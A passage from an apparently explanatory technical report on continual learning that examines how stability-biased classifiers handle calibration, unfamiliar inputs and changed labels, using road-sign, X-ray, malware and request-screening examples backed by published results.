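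Replay partly restores co-observation because it mixes old and new images in the same batches. On ImageNet-100 with labels, storing 6,250 images per chunk matched the saved copies at 80.6%. Storing 12,500 reached 81.3%, which closed about a third of the gap between the saved copies and the staged network. LwF reached 79.9% without storing any images. For a developer who can keep only a few hundred old images, replay should therefore help mainly with retention.

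## How a stability-biased classifier behaves on unfamiliar or changed data

Most of the tests so far scored classifiers on images like those in one of their training tasks. A car's camera also records things that no training task contained, and sometimes the right answer for a familiar sign changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides such changes into two types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same. In semantic shift, the relationship between input and answer changes, and the paper counts both new classes and changed answers as this type. A safety check has to distinguish new classes from changed answers, because a new sign may look unfamiliar, while a sign whose meaning has changed looks the same as before.

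| New data | Road-sign example | Safe behaviour | Likely effect of a stability bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, changed appearance | A stop sign of unfamiliar design | "Stop", or a refusal to decide until an update teaches the design | Slows the correction if the old model misreads the sign |
| New class | A sign that needs a 44th class | A refusal before the update, the new label after it | Keeps old signs recognisable but may leave the new one poorly learned |
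| Changed right answer | A sign that used to ban only lorries from overtaking and now bans all vehicles | An alarm, then the new label | Keeps the outdated answer |
| Outside every task | A round shop logo beside the road | A refusal | Little direct effect, because it protects answers on old tasks |

A classifier with 43 outputs always picks one of them, so it needs an extra rule to refuse an input. The simplest rule is to refuse when the highest predicted probability falls below a threshold.

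### A familiar sign with a new look

If the old model confidently classifies the new stop sign as "no entry", a method that trains the updated model to match the old one's outputs tends to preserve the error. A confidence threshold can catch the error only if the classifier is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.9. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

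ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 0.9 confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 with 0.6 confidence, of which 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, measured ECE at the end of several task sequences, with three training runs for each. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, into five tasks of two classes. In the Atari test, they trained the network on five video games in turn to predict the moves chosen by a trained game-playing program. Every game had the same list of possible moves, so this test comes closest to the stop sign of unfamiliar design. All figures are percentages.

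| Training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | EuroSAT accuracy | EuroSAT ECE | Atari accuracy | Atari ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.9 | 72.4 | 19.8 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 34.6 |
| Replay | 40.4 | 38.4 | 80.6 | 11.1 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| DER++ | 35.2 | 36.5 | 77.4 | 11.3 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Joint | 64.4 | 14.6 | 91.5 | 4.5 | 55.1 | 2.2 |

Networks that forgot less were usually better calibrated, but not on Atari, where replay was nine points more accurate than plain training and 14 points worse calibrated. If all of replay's calibration error there was overconfidence, the network was on average about 78% confident and 29% accurate. DER++ did far better, perhaps because its stored scores record how confident the network used to be. Li and colleagues tested no weight penalties, so these results don't show how EWC affects calibration. *NPCL* (2023) also reports, for two versions of split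 CIFAR, that replay methods can match another method's accuracy and still be worse calibrated.

An ECE pooled across tasks can hide calibration errors in individual tasks. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in every prediction on two equally large tasks, but is 80% accurate on the old task and 100% accurate on the new one. The pooled ECE is zero, although each task has an ECE of ten percentage points. *SAMix* (2025) therefore averages the ECEs of the separate tasks and adds a score that heavily penalises overconfidence.

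The standard correction is temperature scaling, which uses a temperature T, as in distillation, but with its value chosen on validation images. It changes the classifier's confidence but not its top-ranked class. In continual learning, the developer may have validation images only for the newest task, so Li and colleagues also stored some from earlier tasks and calibrated on the mixture. In 34 of their 36 comparisons, this gave a lower ECE than fitting the same correction to the newest task alone. For replay on EuroSAT, temperature scaling on the newest task raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while adding stored images lowered it to 8.2%. A more flexible correction, with a multiplier and an offset for each class, reached 4.7%.

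A single temperature may still not suit every task. *DATS* (2025) found that the best temperature varied between past tasks and was lower for the most recent ones. Since the task an image belongs to is seldom known when a classifier is in use, the method chooses the temperature using distance scores. *MT-CC* (2026) also uses several temperatures and recalibrates after every task.

Recalibrating a validated classifier can disturb it. When Li and colleagues kept the correction in place while training on the next task, replay's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 40.4% to 15.3% with temperature scaling on stored images. A developer can avoid this drop by recalibrating only the finished model, but the probabilities still change. In a two-class system, a temperature of 1.5 lowers a probability of 0.97 to 0.91. The car that brakes only above 0.95 would then no longer brake for that sign, so the engineers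 also have to reset the threshold.

### A sign that needs a new class

Before an update adds the 44th class, the classifier should reject the new sign as unfamiliar. Researchers can test this by using the classes of later tasks as unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) runs this test just before each new task, which gives N − 1 tests in a sequence of N tasks. The classifier has to reject the images before the update and recognise the same images after it.

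Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, ran such tests on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20 classes with a separate output layer for each task. They compared plain training with Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and with memory aware synapses, a weight penalty that Aljundi had developed earlier. They measured AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing. Only images that the network classified correctly counted as familiar, so the scores don't simply reflect lost accuracy.

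The table gives final accuracy and forgetting after ten tasks, and AUC after nine, using the highest predicted probability as the confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Forgetting | AUC, earlier classes | AUC, newest classes | AUC, all learned classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.0% | 36.5 points | 64.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Memory aware synapses | 61.6% | 2.0 points | 75.7% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
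| LwF | 69.4% | 3.5 points | 77.8% | 77.1% | 75.6% |

Both stability biases made old classes easier to distinguish from unseen classes, but made the newest classes harder to distinguish from unseen ones, probably because a restricted network learns the newest classes less well and is less confident about them. Memory aware synapses had the least forgetting, but LwF had better results in all three AUC columns. In the road-sign classifier, a strong weight penalty could keep "stop" well separated from unknown signs, while the network's confidence on the sign added last month is almost as low as on a sign it has never seen.

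Reducing forgetting didn't always improve detection. With one shared output layer and 25 stored images per class, forgetting was 15.6 points for SSIL, a distillation method, and 24.7 points for plain replay. But SSIL had a lower AUC than plain replay on both earlier classes (73.3% vs. 74.6%) and the newest classes (75.1% vs. 78.4%).

Aljundi and colleagues also studied forgotten images, which the network once classified correctly but now gets wrong. They looked for the confidence threshold that best separated these from images it still got right. At the end of the sequence, the best threshold had an error of 36.4% with plain training, 16.3% with memory aware synapses and 17.9% with LwF, where guessing gives 50%. The stability biases left fewer forgotten images, and a confidence threshold could catch more of those that remained. But a threshold could barely separate forgotten images from unseen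 classes, with errors of 48% to 49% for all three methods. A developer therefore can't tell from a refusal whether the image shows a new sign or one the classifier has forgotten.

### A shop logo

Images from outside every task are a harder test of the refusal rule, because no later update will make them familiar. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combined four class-incremental methods with 15 ways of detecting such images. The networks learned either CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time with 2,000 stored images, or ImageNet, 100 classes at a time with 20,000 stored images. In each case, the unfamiliar images came from six other datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs of textures. The table shows the AUC averaged over all 15 detectors, all steps and three training runs.

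| Class-incremental method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUC | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 60.1% | 70.3% | 44.4% | 65.9% |
| BiC | 61.7% | 69.2% | 49.6% | 69.4% |
| WA | 65.9% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 67.0% |

The fourth method, FOSTER, had the highest accuracy (66.0%) and AUC (74.7%) on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, however, WA was more accurate than BiC but worse at detection, so a developer can't infer one score from the other.

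Miao and colleagues trace the errors to two effects that grow as classes accumulate. The network becomes less confident on old classes, often less than on images from outside every task. It also tends to assign these outside images to the newest classes, which supplied most of its recent training data. After several updates, the road-sign classifier might reject an old "give way" sign and confidently read a shop logo as whichever sign it learned last. Detection got worse quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling.

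Their remedy trains an extra output layer to detect unfamiliar inputs. It blends pairs of images from different new classes to imitate such inputs, and trains the layer to tell the blends from real images. It also blends stored old images with new ones to make the layer more confident about old classes. The remedy had the best average AUC in all eight combinations of method and dataset, but it beat the next best detector by only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

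The design suits a validated classifier better than one would expect from its small lead. The feature extractor and the original output layer stay frozen while the extra layer trains, so the detector can add refusals but can't change any approved label.

### A sign whose meaning has changed

When the lorry sign's meaning changes to ban all vehicles from overtaking, the validated decision becomes wrong even though the image has not changed. The classifier is likely to be confident in that decision, and a novelty detector has nothing unusual to detect. A stability bias does most harm in this case because it makes the outdated decision harder to correct.

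Suppose the old model gives the sign a probability of 0.97 for "no overtaking by lorries" and 0.01 for "no overtaking". With distillation of strength λ, the best compromise for the new label is

(1 + 0.01λ)/(1 + λ),

and for the old one 0.97λ/(1 + λ). The new label wins only if λ is below 1/0.96, or about 1.04. If the old probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.3, it would win up to λ = 3.3. So the more confident the approved decision was, the less stability bias it takes to block the correction.

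Replay has a similar problem if the buffer still contains the sign with its old label. If the images are otherwise identical, the classifier will learn to predict the old label whenever that label has more weight in the loss than the new one. EWC may obstruct the correction less because it gives little importance to confident correct decisions, although this is a weakness when those decisions are still valid. The corrected importance measures that protect confident decisions better would also protect outdated ones better.

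Kandel and Dera, in *Adaptive Robust Continual Learning based on Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation*, give more protection to weights whose values are more certain. Each weight has a mean and a variance σ², and the penalty for changing it is multiplied by 1/σ², which is 100 for a variance of 0.01 and 2 for a variance of 0.5. A second version freezes the 90% of weights in each layer with the lowest variance. This is a sensible way to protect knowledge that remains true, but the variance comes from the old data. It doesn't rise when, for example, the law changes, so the weights behind an outdated answer can keep the strongest protection.

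A proved limit can make the correction impossible. If the certified box requires the old label to win on every reviewed image of the sign, projection will undo any update that changes that label. To make the correction, the developer has to remove those images from the requirement and compute a new box.

Outdated test labels also make the scores misleading. If ten of 1,000 reviewed images show the lorry sign and an update classifies all ten correctly, its negative flip rate against the old labels is 1%. An update that keeps the outdated answers has a rate of zero. The labels need to be corrected before the two updates are compared.

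### Training that settles on a wrong answer

Training may show no sign of the problem. In the earlier one-weight model with λ = 9, the loss stops falling and the weight settles at 0.1, even if the right value is now 1.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Stable but Wrong*, to name a state in which learning proceeds normally or settles, but its result remains away from the true objective. They prove in a simple model that a persistent bias in the training signal can cause this state, then deliberately create it in several systems, with five training runs per condition.

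In one experiment, ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-10 and then continued training with a small square marker on every automobile image. The labels were correct, but the marker gave the network a shortcut. Training loss kept falling while accuracy on unmarked automobiles declined. When the researchers added the marker to test images of other classes, 33.5% of the predictions changed, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without it. A second version used wrong labels that depended on the network's own predictions. Final accuracy on automobiles then ranged from 23% to 50%, depending on how long the exposure lasted.

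They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on school mathematics problems. For questions about percentages, ratios and fractions, they multiplied the correct answer by 1.25.

| Training steps with wrong answers | Training loss | Accuracy on affected questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
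| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

A developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that the update had succeeded. Overall accuracy would have shown the problem less clearly than the results on the affected questions, which made up only 207 of the 1,319 test questions.

These experiments apply only partly to stability-biased training. None of them used a stability penalty, and the wrong signal came from the new data, whereas with an outdated decision it comes from the old data or the penalty. A penalty might even have helped here by keeping the model near its earlier correct answers. The experiments are still relevant because they show that a settled loss and steady predictions are not evidence that a classifier is correct. A bias toward old behaviour is also relevant to harmful training data, which *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) shows can damage both retention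 and new learning in continually trained networks.

A chest X-ray example from Zhang and colleagues is closer to the case of a validated classifier. They chose the training and validation images so that every enlarged heart came from one X-ray view and every normal heart from another. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but about 40% when they swapped the views. The pattern was artificial, but the result shows how a classifier can pass validation by relying on the wrong feature. A stability bias applied after validation would help preserve that reliance on the X-ray view.

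### Screening requests and malware

A classifier that screens requests to a language model can receive all four kinds of new data. Users may reword a banned request, a new form of misuse may appear, the company may change its rules, or someone may write in a language missing from the training data. Changed rules are particularly hazardous for a stability-biased classifier because, if the company bans a type of request it used to allow, stored examples labelled "harmless" will pull the classifier back towards allowing it.

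In the work on Android malware detectors described earlier, Ghiani and colleagues call it a "security regression" when a detector misses malware that it caught before an update. The penalty they added reduced these regressions, but on one dataset the detectors also found less of the current and later malware. A request screen therefore needs two scores, one for old misuse that it should still catch and one for misuse that appeared after the last update.

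The comparison is limited because the malware detector read yes-or-no features, while requests are free text. The malware tests also kept the definition of the two classes fixed, so they didn't measure what happens when the rules change.

### Refusals, alarms and human checks

If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a refusal, a calibrated classifier should refuse whenever its confidence is below 0.95. This also loses some good answers, and it is harder to determine how many. For all learned classes together, the best AUC in the Tiny ImageNet table is about 76%. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that refused 5% of familiar images would then catch only 26% of unfamiliar ones. Catching 69% would mean refusing 31% of familiar images, which is hardly practical for a car.

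The same weak detector can work much better as a drift alarm, which counts refusals over many images. Suppose the classifier normally refuses 50 of 1,000 images. If a tenth of the images became unfamiliar, it would refuse about 71, roughly three standard deviations more than usual. If only 1% became unfamiliar, the developer would need about 100,000 images to see an equally clear change. Successive video frames show nearly the same scene, so the developer would have to count separate scenes rather than frames.

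Forgetting can also degrade the alarm for unfamiliar images. In another test by Aljundi and colleagues, a network learned to recognise flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions and then letters. One detector measured how far an image's internal features lay from the average for each class. With plain training, it separated the newest classes from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.0% after the actions task, but only 30.1% after the letters task, when the only unseen task left was house numbers. It tended to rate the house numbers as more familiar than the letters. A detector based on a separate generative network did even worse on earlier classes, with an AUC below 1% under both stability biases, partly because that network also forgot. The simple confidence score performed best overall. Keeping the approved model and its detector unchanged beside the updated one would avoid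 this decay, although the old detector would then flag newly learned signs as unfamiliar.

An alarm based only on images cannot detect that the lorry sign has a new meaning. Someone has to follow changes in the law or compare recent decisions with fresh labels. If the sign appears in 1% of images, a weekly check of 100 random images has a 37% chance of missing it. Checking ten images from every class always includes the sign but requires 430 images, and it helps only if the labeller knows the new rule.

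Once someone finds the outdated decision, the developer can remove its protection. If the method stores old images, the developer must give those of the sign the new label and delete any scores stored for them. This is harder with EWC, which averages its importance values over all the old images, so removing one sign's contribution requires the old images or a separate record for each class.

The best evidence that a targeted correction works comes from Zhang and colleagues. They continued training the network that had learned the automobile shortcut, using correctly labelled images of unmarked automobiles and marked images of other classes. The share of predictions that the marker changed fell from 33.5% to about 10%, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Training on the same images without the marker reduced that share by only 8.7 points, compared with 23.4 with the marker.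 The correction did no evident harm to a network that had never learned the shortcut. In a separate simulated search for the best experimental conditions, five observations from a neglected region corrected a wrong ranking in all 19 runs, while ten random observations corrected it in none. The researchers already knew what the error was in both experiments, and they offer no general way to find unknown errors.

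Reviewing the 60 decisions that an update changed, as in the earlier example, is an efficient way to find new errors, but it misses outdated decisions that the stability bias has preserved, because their outputs stayed the same. Reviewers also need to check the unchanged decisions in any class whose meaning or rules have changed. If ten of the 1,000 images show the lorry sign, this adds at most 50 minutes to the five-hour review.
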